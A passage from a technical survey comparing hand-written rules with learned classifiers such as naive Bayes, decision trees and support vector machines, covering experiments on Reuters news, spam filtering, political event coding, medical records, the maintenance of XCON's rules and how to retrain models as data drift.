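Naive Bayes can also manage with few examples, for a different reason. It estimates each probability from its own count, so one story helps with thousands of estimates at once. Ng and Jordan showed that the number of examples needed to get all the estimates roughly right grows with the logarithm of n. The chance that a single estimate from m stories is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2 × e^(−0.02m). The Reuters vocabulary needs 19,924 estimates, two for each word, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 19,924 times this bound. Keeping that total to 5 per cent takes m =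 680 stories in each class. A vocabulary ten times as large would take 795.

Even when each estimate is good, thousands of small errors could add up and change the decision. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires that a fixed share of all the variables carry evidence about the category, which is the opposite of Winnow's condition. The total evidence then grows with n and outweighs the errors, and naive Bayes gets close to its lowest possible error after a number of examples proportional to log n. The guarantee for logistic regression takes a number proportional to n. With enough examples, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it approaches the best linear classifier.

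News text only partly fits the theorem's assumptions. Joachims's word bands suggest that many words carry evidence, but the theorem also excludes variables that are almost always 0, and most words are absent from almost every story. An error of 0.1 makes an estimate of a word's frequency useless if the word occurs in only 1 per cent of stories.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 data sets from the University of California, Irvine machine learning repository, averaging results over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes tended to be more accurate when examples were few, and logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as they increased. The exceptions were mainly small data sets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up. Most of the comparisons stopped at a few hundred examples.

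### Overfitting in the Reuters and medical collections

Overfitting means adapting to chance features of the training examples, so that a classifier does worse on new ones. Joachims looked for it in both of his collections. His linear support vector machine did better than every older method even with the whole vocabulary, and his kernels for products of words showed no overfitting either. With products of up to five words, the classifier had about 8 × 10^17 implicit weights, one for each possible product, and only 9,603 stories to learn from, but its breakeven point was just 0.3 points lower than with products of up to four.

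The decision-tree program C4.5 did much worse on the medical abstracts. It overfitted heavily when Joachims gave it more than 500 words. Its breakeven point was 50.0 per cent, compared with 57.0 for naive Bayes and about 66 for the support vector machines. These figures are all lower than the Reuters ones, so the medical categories were harder for every method.

A tree is vulnerable to chance matches because it is built by choosing the single best word for ever smaller groups of documents. Suppose a branch has ten documents left. A word that occurs in half of all documents but has nothing to do with the category has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching the ten labels exactly, either by appearing in all the members and none of the rest or the reverse. Among 500 such words, about one would match by luck. Among 15,561, the size of the medical vocabulary, about 30 would. Most words in abstracts are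 rarer, so the real numbers are lower, but they still rise as the vocabulary grows.

A weighted sum fits every weight to the whole collection, so it has no small groups. Gabrilovich and Markovitch later found that the tree does better on collections where a few words decide the category. Joachims's test also slightly favoured C4.5 and the other older methods, because he tried several vocabulary sizes for each and reported the result that was best on the test documents.

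### How far Dumais and colleagues could cut the examples

Dumais and colleagues measured how many examples a linear support vector machine needs. They took the ten largest Reuters categories, removed most of the stories that belonged to each, and refitted the model. For the smaller sets, they averaged the results from several random samples.

| Share of member stories kept | Breakeven point |
|---|---|
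| 100% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 86.2% |
| 1% | 72.6% |

Removing nine tenths of the member stories lowered the score by only 2.4 points. With 1 per cent left, most categories had fewer than five, and the results became unstable. Dumais and colleagues concluded that 20 or more member stories generally give stable results, which is a small number for a model with 300 weights.

The experiment kept all the non-members, however, so the model still learned from thousands of stories which words count against a category. An organisation that labelled only a tenth of its archive would also have only a tenth of the non-members, and the loss might be larger. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rare category from a big archive, but it didn't test whether a small archive is enough.

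The ten largest categories were also the ones with more than enough examples. The other 108 shared a quarter of the training examples, an average of roughly 25 each, and since their sizes vary so much, many must have had fewer than 20. Including them lowered the average breakeven point from 92 to 87 per cent. The shortage was far worse for the companies that LEXIS-NEXIS wanted to index, and rules based on their names needed no examples.

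## Which did better when both were tried on the same task?

An organisation with labelled examples, which LEXIS-NEXIS lacked for rarely mentioned companies, can test written rules and a fitted model on the same cases and count the errors. Nobody did this with Construe's stories, but several groups did so elsewhere, mostly between 1990 and 2014, before large language models took over much of this work.

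A few of these tests changed only whether a person or a program wrote the rules. Others compared learned rules with learned weights. The best-known spam comparison made both changes at once, testing hand-written rules against learned weights, so its result is harder to interpret.

### Equal hours of writing and labelling

In *Rule Writing or Annotation* (2000), Ngai and Yarowsky compared what students could achieve by writing rules and by labelling examples for the same number of hours. The task was to mark the base noun phrases in a sentence, which are those that contain no smaller noun phrase. For example, "The man ran" contains one, "The man", and "New York Friday" contains two, "New York" and "Friday".

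Seventeen advanced computer science students wrote rules about sequences of words and parts of speech. A typical rule marks an article, any adjectives after it and the nouns that follow. The students could check their rules at any time against 100 correctly marked sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text that specialists had analysed. They worked for 1.5 to 9 hours, with an average of five.

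Seven graduate students marked phrases instead. After about 15 minutes of practice, each marked 500 sentences in ten batches, which took just under three hours at an average of 17 minutes per batch. After every batch, a learning program built a new classifier from the sentences marked so far.

The program also chose the sentences for people to mark. It trained three classifiers on different parts of the marked text and selected the 50 sentences on which the classifiers disagreed most. This method, a form of active learning, saves people from marking sentences that the program already handles well. In a simulation with the Treebank's own labels, it roughly halved the amount of marked text needed to reach a given accuracy.

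Ngai and Yarowsky scored the results by F-measure, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They compared all seven annotators with only the six best of the 17 rule writers, and the rule writers still did worse. The difference was significant at the 2 per cent level after 100 minutes of work and at the 5 per cent level up to at least 2.5 hours. Beyond that, the rule writers' scores varied too much for a firm conclusion, although the annotators' average was higher throughout.

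The student annotators' accuracy limited what the classifiers could learn from them. When the annotators marked 100 test sentences themselves, their F-measures against the Treebank ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and each classifier scored close to the annotator who had trained it.

The learning program, a system by Ramshaw and Marcus, learns an ordered list of rules, each of which corrects mistakes left by earlier rules. Both groups therefore ended up with logical rules, so this result is not evidence about weighted sums. The program derived better rules from three hours of labels than the students wrote.

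The test favoured labelling in one respect, because active learning directed the annotators to the most useful sentences and the rule writers had no similar help. Both groups also relied on the 100 Treebank sentences, and anyone starting on a new language would need to obtain a similar set.

### Rare patterns

A year earlier, Brill and Ngai had found a much smaller difference on the same task in *Man vs. Machine* (1999). They gave 11 students and the same learning program 25,000 words of marked text. The students, who had chosen the exercise over a harder final project, spent about six hours each on their rules. The best student's F-measure was 88.4, and the program's was 89.0. The top three students averaged within 0.5 points of the program on precision and 1.1 on recall.

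Ngai and Yarowsky later cited this study as evidence that people can do as well as the program in some circumstances. Brill and Ngai themselves said that the students came fairly close to the program but didn't match it. Their test didn't count the effort of labeling, since the students and the program got the same labeled text. Given 200,000 words, the program reached 92.0, but the students probably wouldn't have gained much from reading eight times as much text.

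Brill and Ngai also worked out where the students fell behind. They sorted the test phrases by their sequence of parts of speech, such as article-adjective-noun, and counted how often each sequence occurred in the training text.

| Occurrences in the training text | Top three students' recall | Program's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| fewer than 6 | 54.8% | 62.8% |

The students did as well as the program on common phrases and worse on rare ones. They wrote between 16 and 61 rules each, while the program learned 500 from the larger text. A rule that fixes three or four cases is hardly worth a person's time, but a program can add hundreds of them. Of all these tests, this one probably shows most clearly that people lose accuracy when the evidence is spread over many small pieces.

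The program had its own weakness with rare cases. The sentence "The shares fell 1 1/4 to 51 1/2" contains two number phrases, but the training text had no sentences of this kind, and the program marked everything from the first number to the last as one phrase. None of the students made this mistake. Their rules also did about as well on the test sentences as on the training text, so the rules had not overfitted.

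### 1,500 hours of patterns

The labour saving was much larger in Riloff's test, reported in *An Empirical Study of Automated Dictionary Construction for Information Extraction* (1996). Information extraction means finding particular facts in a text, such as who attacked whom and with what weapon. A University of Massachusetts program did this for news about terrorism in Latin America, using a dictionary of patterns. One pattern matches "was murdered" and records the subject of the sentence as a victim. Developers had spent about 1,500 hours building the dictionary by hand, and the program had the highest combined recall and precision in a 1991 contest.

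Riloff's system, AutoSlog, derived patterns from 772 texts in which people had already marked 4,780 phrases as victims, attackers, targets or weapons. For each phrase, it looked for the word that gave the phrase its role, usually a verb, and built a pattern around it. It proposed 1,237 different patterns, many of them useless. From a sentence about kidnappers who "took" a two-year-old boy, it built a pattern that marked anyone who is taken as a kidnapping victim, even a child taken to school. A graduate student went through the list in five hours and kept 450 patterns.

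Riloff then ran the same program with each dictionary on two sets of 100 new texts. AutoSlog's dictionary reached 96.3 per cent of the hand-built dictionary's F-measure on one set and 99.7 per cent on the other. The hand-built dictionary did slightly better, but AutoSlog had helped fill some of its gaps before the test.

The five hours do not include marking the phrases in the 772 texts. The time the contest organisers had spent on these texts is no guide, because they had recorded much more about each one than AutoSlog needed. But in Riloff's preliminary experiments, a user could mark the phrases in 160 texts in about eight hours. At that speed the 772 texts would take about 39 hours, bringing the total to about 3 per cent of the time spent on the hand-built dictionary. Learning the patterns saved labour but did not improve accuracy, and the comparison is unusually clean because both sides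 used the same program and type of pattern.

### Outlook's patterns and naive Bayes

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, compared a fitted model, naive Bayes with single words as inputs, against the spam filter in Microsoft Outlook 2000. The filter used 58 patterns, which the researchers presumed were hand-written rules. One pattern matches messages whose body contains ",000", "!!" and "$".

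The test collection held 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones that the first author had received. It included only the first five legitimate messages from each sender, on the assumption that regular correspondents would soon be in the address book and their mail would bypass the filter. The researchers trained naive Bayes on nine tenths of the messages and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each message was tested once.

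Blocking a legitimate message is usually worse than letting spam through, so the tests used three weights, which counted a blocked legitimate message as 1, 9 or 999 times as bad as a missed spam message. The weight of 999 represents a filter that deletes blocked messages unread. The weight of 9 represents a filter that returns a blocked message and asks the sender to send it again to a private address. The weight of 1 leaves out the sender's trouble.

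They then divided the weighted errors without a filter by the weighted errors with one, so a value above 1 means the filter is worth having. Outlook's patterns caught 255 of the 481 spam messages, missed 226 and blocked 13 legitimate ones. With a weight of 9 for each blocked legitimate message, the patterns' errors add up to 226 + 13 × 9 = 343, compared with 481 without a filter. The ratio is 481 / 343 = 1.40. The table shows naive Bayes with the best settings for each weight.

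| Cost of a blocked legitimate message | Filter | Spam caught | Precision | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | naive Bayes | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.95 |
| 1 | Outlook patterns | 53.0% | 95.2% | 2.01 |
| 9 | naive Bayes | 75.9% | 98.5% | 2.83 |
| 9 | Outlook patterns | 53.0% | 95.2% | 1.40 |
| 999 | naive Bayes | 47.0% | 98.8% | 0.15 |
| 999 | Outlook patterns | 53.0% | 95.2% | 0.04 |

Naive Bayes did better at every penalty tested for blocking legitimate messages, but neither filter was worth using when blocking one legitimate message counted as much as letting through 999 spam messages. Even at its most cautious, naive Bayes blocked about three legitimate messages, which counted as much as letting through 2,997 spam messages.

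In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues at the same laboratory repeated the comparison on a different collection, which combined what seem to be the same 481 spam messages with 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists. Naive Bayes caught 82 per cent of the spam with 99 per cent precision, and Outlook's patterns caught 53 per cent with 88 per cent precision. The patterns' precision was much lower than on the first collection only because there were four times as many legitimate messages to block by mistake. They blocked about 1.5 per cent of the legitimate messages here and 2.1 per cent in the first collection.

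These tests are less fair to written rules than the tests on noun phrases. Microsoft wrote the patterns for every Outlook user, while naive Bayes was trained and tested on one person's mail. Adapting the patterns to that mailbox might have narrowed the gap, but few users would do this. Naive Bayes also stayed ahead with very small training sets, in an experiment that went down to about 100 messages.

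Naive Bayes beat the Outlook patterns because somebody had chosen its words and weights by counting real messages, not because it used more variables. With a cost of 1, it did best on the first collection with just 50 words, fewer than the number of Outlook patterns. Adding words beyond a certain point made it worse, and its advantage over the patterns disappeared above 550 words. Androutsopoulos and colleagues explained that the added words did little to separate spam from legitimate mail. Naive Bayes also counts overlapping evidence more than once, which probably hurt its results too.

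### Learned rules against weights on Reuters stories

The comparisons on the Reuters collection included no hand-written rules. Joachims, and separately Dumais and colleagues, compared decision trees, which test one word at a time, with linear support vector machines. Each path through a tree amounts to a clause, so these tests compare logical classifiers with weighted ones, both trained on the same 9,603 stories. Dumais and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of words, 300 per category.

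On the ten largest categories, their trees had an average breakeven point of 88.4 per cent, and the support vector machine had 92.0 per cent. The table gives breakeven points from both studies for six of these categories.

| Category | Dumais and colleagues: tree | Dumais and colleagues: linear model | Joachims: tree | Joachims: linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 89.7 | 93.6 | 85.3 | 92.6 |
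| Interest | 67.1 | 77.7 | 49.1 | 69.8 |
| Grain | 85.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| Foreign exchange | 66.2 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Wheat | 92.5 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| Corn | 91.8 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 86.0 |

Joachims's best results, 86.0 and 86.4 per cent over all 90 of his categories, come from support vector machines with kernels. These models are not weighted sums of single words, so they do not belong in a comparison of rules with such sums.

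The trees did better on Wheat and Corn in both studies, probably because a story about wheat nearly always contains the word *wheat*. The tree's first test therefore settles most cases, and a few more tests remove the exceptions. A linear model spreads weight over hundreds of other words, and the ones that matter little add noise. Gabrilovich and Markovitch found the same pattern in collections where a few words decide the category. The evidence for Interest, by contrast, is spread over many words.

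The margins on Wheat and Corn are small. Each category had fewer than 100 test stories, so one story changes recall by more than a point, and the trees' 0.7-point lead on Wheat in Dumais and colleagues' test is about one story. Two different tree programs came out ahead on both categories, which makes chance less likely, but they used the same test stories. On foreign exchange, the better method differed between the two studies.

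Not every weighted sum beat the trees. In Dumais and colleagues' test, naive Bayes averaged 81.5 per cent on the ten categories, seven points below the trees, although it used 50 words instead of 300. A method that averages the word weights of the stories in each category scored 64.6. The support vector machine leads because of how it chooses the weights as well as because it adds them up.

Other ways of learning rules from text did better than a single tree. Dumais and colleagues mention a system by Apte and others that combined 100 decision trees and scored 87.8 per cent over all categories, slightly above the 87.0 that Dumais and colleagues got. A single tree is a set of logical conditions, but a vote among 100 trees is a kind of sum, so this result does not favour either logical conditions or sums.

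Cohen and Singer compared RIPPER, which learns a small set of clauses, with sleeping-experts, which gives a weight to every short phrase in the training text. Both algorithms let the effect of a word depend on the words around it, but they otherwise have almost nothing in common. Both generally did better than other researchers' earlier methods, so learned rules were still competitive in the late 1990s, even with every word in the collection available to them.

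### 500 patterns for political events

The test in which written rules most often did better comes from political science. Researchers who study relations between states turn news reports into data by recording who did what to whom, using standard types of action such as accusing, consulting or using force. Schrodt and Donald built two programs that could do this with 22 types of action (*Machine Coding of Events Data*, 1990).

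One of them, WINR, learned from examples. For each word, it computed the share of the word's occurrences that fell under each type of action, then added the shares for the words in a sentence. In "Mubarak Receives Message From Mitterand", the words *receives* and *message* each had a share of 0.30 for consulting. Their total of 0.60 beat the total for commenting, 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so the program chose consulting. This is a weighted sum with weights taken from counts, as in naive Bayes.

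The other program, KEDS, used about 500 patterns that Schrodt and Donald wrote while reading some 2,000 news agency reports on the Middle East. The reading and coding took about six hours of work in total. One pattern identified diplomatic visits by looking for *left*, up to five other words, and then *today*. If no pattern matched, the program recorded a comment.

Schrodt and Donald put the accuracy of the patterns in KEDS at 70 to 80 per cent. WINR was right on 33 to 51 per cent of unseen cases, depending on the collection, and on 62 to 64 per cent if it could learn from each mistake as it went. These figures cannot show which method was better, because KEDS worked on news agency reports, while WINR worked on short summaries from an index and from two older research projects.

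They also tried each program on the kind of text for which the other had been developed. KEDS got 38 per cent right on 5,000 summaries from one of the older projects. WINR got 43 per cent right on unseen summaries from that project after training on about 2,000 others. When WINR was trained on the summaries and tested on the news agency reports, it got only 26 per cent right. KEDS's hand-written patterns therefore lost less accuracy on a new source, but WINR did slightly better on the summaries, and neither program did well.

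The 38 per cent was partly due to the default answer. KEDS labelled more than half of the summaries as comments, and 81 per cent of those labels were wrong. The patterns were far more reliable when they matched something. KEDS labelled 300 summaries as accusations and 83 as rejections, and 94 per cent and 88 per cent of those labels were correct. Users who cared only about accusations could rely on the ones the program found, though it missed many.

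WINR's results also show overfitting. The full set of 8,000 summaries contained about 4,000 different word stems, and the program learned from only about 2,000 of the summaries. It got 90 per cent of those summaries right, but only 43 per cent of the new ones. The right answers were also uncertain. In one comparison that Schrodt and Donald cite, coders from two different projects agreed on only 42 per cent of individual events.

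Schrodt and Donald thought an advantage of written patterns was that others could build on them, since another university could load theirs from a disk and continue where they had stopped. Ngai and Yarowsky argued that it is hard, if not impossible, for one person to continue another's rule list, while labelled sentences from different people can go into one file. They may have disagreed because the two kinds of rules interact differently. KEDS stopped at the first pattern that matched, so a new pattern affected only the sentences it matched. A noun phrase rule changes brackets left by earlier rules, so a change early in the list can disrupt everything after it.

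### Contests on medical records

Written rules did well for longer in medicine. In a contest on assigning standard diagnosis codes to radiology reports, expert rules matched or beat purely statistical systems, according to *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*. Unlike the Carnegie Group team, these experts had coding guides, written for human coders, that already described each code in words. The paper warns that writing rules would take much more work with ten times as many codes, and it automates several of the steps.

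In 2008 the research programme i2b2 held a contest that shows another difficulty for fitted models. As *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009) explains, the task was to read hospital discharge summaries and decide whether obesity and 15 related diseases were present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. Some answers had no training examples. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* notes that no training document was labelled "absent" or "questionable" for depression in the part of the task based on explicit statements. A model can't learn to give an answer that is missing from its training data, but a person can still write a rule that treats "denies depression" as absent.

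The scoring made this more important, because the organisers averaged the scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counted as much as a common one. Savova, Clark and colleagues, from the Mayo Clinic and MITRE, entered a system that combined rules and machine learning. Its F-measure was 0.74 for diseases stated explicitly and 0.62 for diseases a reader would have to infer.

The next year's i2b2 contest, on finding medications in discharge summaries, let teams label their own training data. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* lists the five best systems. The University of Sydney came first with an F-measure of 85.7, and the next best scored 82.1. Sydney was the only one of the five to label its own training data and the only one to use any machine learning. At least one of the other teams relied on simple rules and word lists because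 it was short of time. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that some groups wrote rules because they weren't given labelled data.

By 2014 the gap was about one point in another i2b2 contest, on risk factors for heart disease. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* reports F-measures of 0.928 and 0.927 for the two best systems, which combined hand-written knowledge with learning from data. The best system built only from hand-written knowledge scored 0.917, ahead of another combined system at 0.897. The paper's own neural network later reached 0.937.

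### The price of a label

None of these tests varied the number of words a rule writer had to handle, so they don't directly measure how much a larger vocabulary hurts a rule writer. The indirect evidence is mixed. Rare patterns lowered the accuracy of Brill and Ngai's students, but naive Bayes beat Outlook's patterns with 50 words and did worse with hundreds more. On the Reuters stories, the linear model beat the trees by 3.6 points when both had the same 300 words. This shows an advantage of weights over learned rules, and no person had to write rules for the 300 words.

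The availability of suitable labelled examples explains more of the results. Hand-written rules were strongest where examples were missing or came from another source, as with the 2008 medical records and KEDS's patterns. Where people had already labelled many cases, learning usually matched or beat the rules and took much less work.

The labour comparison also depends on the number of categories. In the Carnegie Group pilot, writing rules took about one person-month per category, or roughly 160 hours. If someone could label a Reuters story in one minute, labelling all 9,603 training stories would also take about 160 hours, but those labels would cover every category. Reuters had already paid its staff to label the stories for other reasons, so researchers got the labels for free.

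For a rare category, however, writing a rule takes less time than finding enough examples to fit a model. Dumais and colleagues found that 20 or more member stories usually gave stable results. If one story in 1,000 belongs to the category, someone would have to read about 20,000 stories to find 20 members, which would take about 330 hours at the same speed.

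## What happens to rules and models when the data change?

An organisation pays for rules or labels to build a classifier, and pays again when the documents change. Researchers call this change drift. For example, a company might fit a spam filter to its mail at the end of 2019, when 20 per cent of the messages are spam. The mail can then drift in three ways.

- New words appear. Messages about *covid* arrive in 2020, and the filter has no weight for the word. The inputs have changed, even if the other words in those messages mean what they always did.
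- Spam becomes more common. Its share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while spam and legitimate messages each read as before.
- A word changes its meaning. In 2019 *zoom* mostly came from advertisements for cameras. A year later it mostly comes from colleagues sending links to video meetings.

Real mail usually drifts in all these ways at once, but some do more harm than others. A linear model ignores a word it has never seen, so it loses only the evidence that word would have given. An outdated weight for *zoom* is worse, because it pushes every Zoom meeting invitation towards the spam folder.

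When the share of spam grows, a hand-written rule still catches about the same percentage of spam and blocks about the same percentage of legitimate mail. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, rises. If a rule catches 80 per cent of spam and blocks 1 per cent of legitimate mail, then among 1,000 messages with 200 spam it catches 160 and wrongly blocks 8, a precision of 95 per cent. With 500 spam, it catches 400 and wrongly blocks 5, a precision of 99 per cent. Outlook's patterns were less precise on the collection with more legitimate mail for the same reason.

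### XCON's 6,200 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, ran one of the best-known rule-based programs of the 1980s, first named R1 and later XCON. Customers chose their own parts for a VAX computer, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. The program completed each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so parts fitted together. XCON consisted of if-then rules, though it was not a classifier, and the people who worked on it published figures on its upkeep.

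| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | new abilities and corrections |
| mid-1980s | 2,500 | all VAX-11 systems made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules changing each year |

McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives the counts up to 1980. He built the first version of XCON at Carnegie Mellon University and was surprised that special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. The rewrite took four person-months and removed about 150 rules that repeated one another or that a more general rule could replace. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece makes a rule base convoluted, and he expected XCON to need another rewrite.

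Digital planned a group of 12 people for the first year, five of them to maintain and extend the rules. Each of the five took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, errors in the input and false alarms. Only the first two concerned the rules themselves, which suggests faults in the rules on roughly 16 per cent of orders.

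Polit, who worked at Digital, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that R1 had 2,500 rules in the mid-1980s. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually trained people for this work through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck thus recurred with every revision.

The last count of XCON's rules, 6,200, comes from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. If half of those rules changed in a year, that would be about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

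Drift caused only part of this work. By McDermott's figures, about 250 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 gave the program new abilities, such as planning the layout of a computer room. The other 100 filled gaps that problem reports revealed. The later counts do not separate new products from corrections and extensions.

### How a new rule can disable an old one

Adding a clause to the Wheat rule can only let in more stories, so the effect is easy to predict. XCON's rules were harder to change because they passed facts to one another through a shared list, which OPS5 calls working memory. On each cycle, the program finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, applies one of them, and starts again with the altered list.

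Suppose a mail program works this way and has three rules.

1. If the sender is unknown and the message has a link, record that the message is suspicious.
2. If the message is suspicious and mentions a password, move it to the spam folder.
3. If the message is suspicious and has an attachment, scan the attachment for viruses.

Customers complain that their messages end up in the spam folder, so someone adds a fourth rule that removes the label "suspicious" if the sender's address belongs to a customer's company. This fixes the problem. But if the fourth rule runs before the third, the program stops scanning customers' attachments, even though nobody changed the scanning rule.

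Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, analysed this kind of interaction in a program that turned astronomers' observing plans into the parameters needed for scheduling. Eight months after the program went into operation, its main developer handed it over to a colleague who barely knew it. The rules were grouped into files by function, which made it easy to find an existing rule to copy when writing a new one, but hard to see what the new rule would affect elsewhere.

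Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing an arrow between two rules whenever an action of one could create or remove a fact that the other needs. A new rule directly affects every rule that reads a fact it creates or, as in the mail example, removes. With n rules there can be at most n² arrows, which is 722,500 for 850 rules and about 38 million for 6,200. The share of these arrows that exist measures how tightly the rules depend on one another. Most pairs of rules in a real program are unconnected, but a maintainer who doesn't know which are connected has to search for them. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool to draw the arrows when they wrote.

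McDermott's early experience was better. In 1980 Digital asked for a second pass over incomplete orders and for special treatment of some large customers, neither of which he had planned for. Both required virtually no change to the existing rules. The new rules for large customers recognised a special case and altered the relevant facts, and the old rules then handled the rest of the order. XCON had fewer than a thousand rules at the time, so this is weak evidence about the program that Soloway and colleagues described seven years later.

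The order in which rules run also causes trouble. When two rules match and one uses all the other's facts plus more, OPS5 gives priority to the more specific one, and McDermott relied heavily on this. Adding a rule for a special case can therefore keep a general rule from running. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that with such strategies nobody can judge whether a rule is correct without considering the others. They also warn that a logical check will miss some contradictions. For example, if one rule makes every message from the finance department confidential and another makes every such message public, the check will pass because the rules are consistent as long as the department never sends one.

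### Refitting a linear model

The weights of a linear model depend on one another at least as much as XCON's rules did. The weight for *interest* depends on how often *interest* and *rate* occur together, so adding a word to the model can change hundreds of other weights. But no one has to trace these effects, because a program recomputes all the weights from the examples.

Dumais and colleagues needed an average of 0.26 seconds of processor time on their 1998 PC to fit the weights for one category, or about half a minute for all 118. Selecting the 300 words for each category took much longer, but a program did that too. Dumais and colleagues listed ease of updating among the advantages of learned classifiers, though they did not test updating on data that changed over time.

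People still have to label new examples, and old ones can outweigh them. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and the company's archive has 100 messages containing *zoom*, of which 90 are spam. From now on, nine in ten messages with the word are legitimate. After 100 new messages, as many as were in the archive, the totals are 100 spam and 100 legitimate, so the filter only now treats the word as neutral. Deleting the archive would correct this sooner, but the filter would also lose what it learned from the archive about words whose use hasn't changed.

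Online updating avoids the choice between keeping and deleting by adjusting the current weights after each new labelled message, with the same formula that fits a logistic regression. Suppose the word *invoice* has a weight of −2 because it used to indicate legitimate mail, and spammers start using it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each new spam message contains only that word and the model has no constant.

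- With a step size of 0.1, the first message raises the weight by 0.088, and the weight passes zero after 29 messages.
- With a step size of 1, the first message raises it by 0.88, and it passes zero after three.

With a step ten times as large, the model adapts faster, but a mislabelled message does ten times as much damage. No single step size suits every word, because some words change their meaning overnight while most never do.

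### Correcting only the constant

If only the share of spam changes, the weights can stay as they are. Bayes's theorem splits the log-odds that a message is spam into two parts. With s for the share of spam,

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s)) + ln(probability of these words in spam / probability of these words in legitimate mail)

The second part depends on the content of spam and legitimate messages, which has not changed, so only the first part needs updating. It is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 at 20 per cent spam and ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 at 50 per cent. The company therefore adds the difference, 1.39, to the constant and leaves every weight unchanged.

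Adding 1.39 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by four. A message that the old filter rated at 20 per cent now gets 50, one at 40 per cent gets 73, and one at 95 per cent gets 99. The ranking of messages stays the same, so moving the threshold instead could produce the same yes-or-no decisions. The correction matters most to someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to weigh the harm of blocking a message.

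The company needs few labels to estimate the share of spam. If a person labels 400 messages chosen at random, the estimate will usually be within five percentage points of the truth. However, 400 labels are far too few to refit thousands of weights.

*Avazu CTR Prediction* (2015), a presentation from a contest to predict ad clicks, contains a similar formula. It compares the average predicted probability with the average observed rate on the same data and shifts every prediction by the difference in log-odds. This works well when the two averages are close, as they were in the contest, but otherwise the shift is too small. For example, if half of the messages have a predicted probability of 0.1 and half 0.7, the average is 0.4. If the observed share is 0.5, the formula adds 0.41 to the log-odds, which raises the average only to 0.46. Repeating the step closes the rest of the gap.

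Both corrections assume that the wording of spam has not changed, which is often doubtful. Spam may have become more common because of one new campaign, which would also have changed the wording.

### How often to retrain

Each day without retraining makes a model more outdated, and each retraining costs something, if only computing time and checks. A simple calculation shows how these balance. Suppose the number of extra mistakes per day starts at zero after each retraining and rises by a every day. Suppose also that one retraining costs as much as c mistakes. With T days between retrainings, the average cost per day is

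c / T + a × T / 2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at T = √(2c / a). If the filter makes two more mistakes each day than the day before, and retraining costs as much as 400 mistakes, the best interval is 20 days. Cutting the cost of retraining to a quarter halves the interval to 10 days. The formula assumes steady drift, so a fixed schedule will do badly if the data change suddenly.

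Advertising data change quickly, but labeling them costs nothing. Google (2013) described models with billions of distinct input variables that predict whether a person will click on an advertisement next to search results. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) covers the same task on a site with over 750 million daily users and a million advertisers. New advertisements and users arrive all the time, and a model with a variable for each one has no weights for the new ones. The labels come from recording whether people click.

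Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* explains that companies train such models continuously on real-time data, because new advertisements, new users and changing audiences quickly make the models outdated. At a news agency, by contrast, an editor has to supply each label, so c is much larger, and the vocabulary of grain reports changes slowly.

### Labels that arrive late or never

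Continuous training is difficult when labels arrive late. When Twitter shows an advertisement, it doesn't yet know whether the user will click. The program can wait a day for clicks before using the example, but then the model is always a day behind. If it records "no click" immediately, some labels will be wrong because some users click later.

One remedy is to record "no click" at once and add a second example, labelled "click", if a click comes later. If 50 of 1,000 showings lead to clicks, the training data contain 1,000 examples without a click and 50 with one, so clicks make up 50 of 1,050, or 4.8 per cent instead of 5. The distortion is much larger for common events. If people respond to 500 of 1,000 showings, the data contain 500 responses in 1,500 examples, or 33 per cent instead of 50. A program can correct the error by reporting the model's odds instead of its probability, because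 the odds in the data, 500 to 1,000, equal the true probability of 0.5. This works only if the clicks eventually arrive.

A spam filter gets few labels for the messages it blocks, because people report spam that reaches their inbox but seldom check the spam folder for legitimate messages. If the filter wrongly blocks meeting invitations because of *zoom*, it will rarely get examples that would correct the word's weight. Retraining every day wouldn't fix this, because the filter's own decisions determine which labels it receives. The company can avoid the problem by having someone label a random sample of the blocked messages.

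### Spammers as teachers

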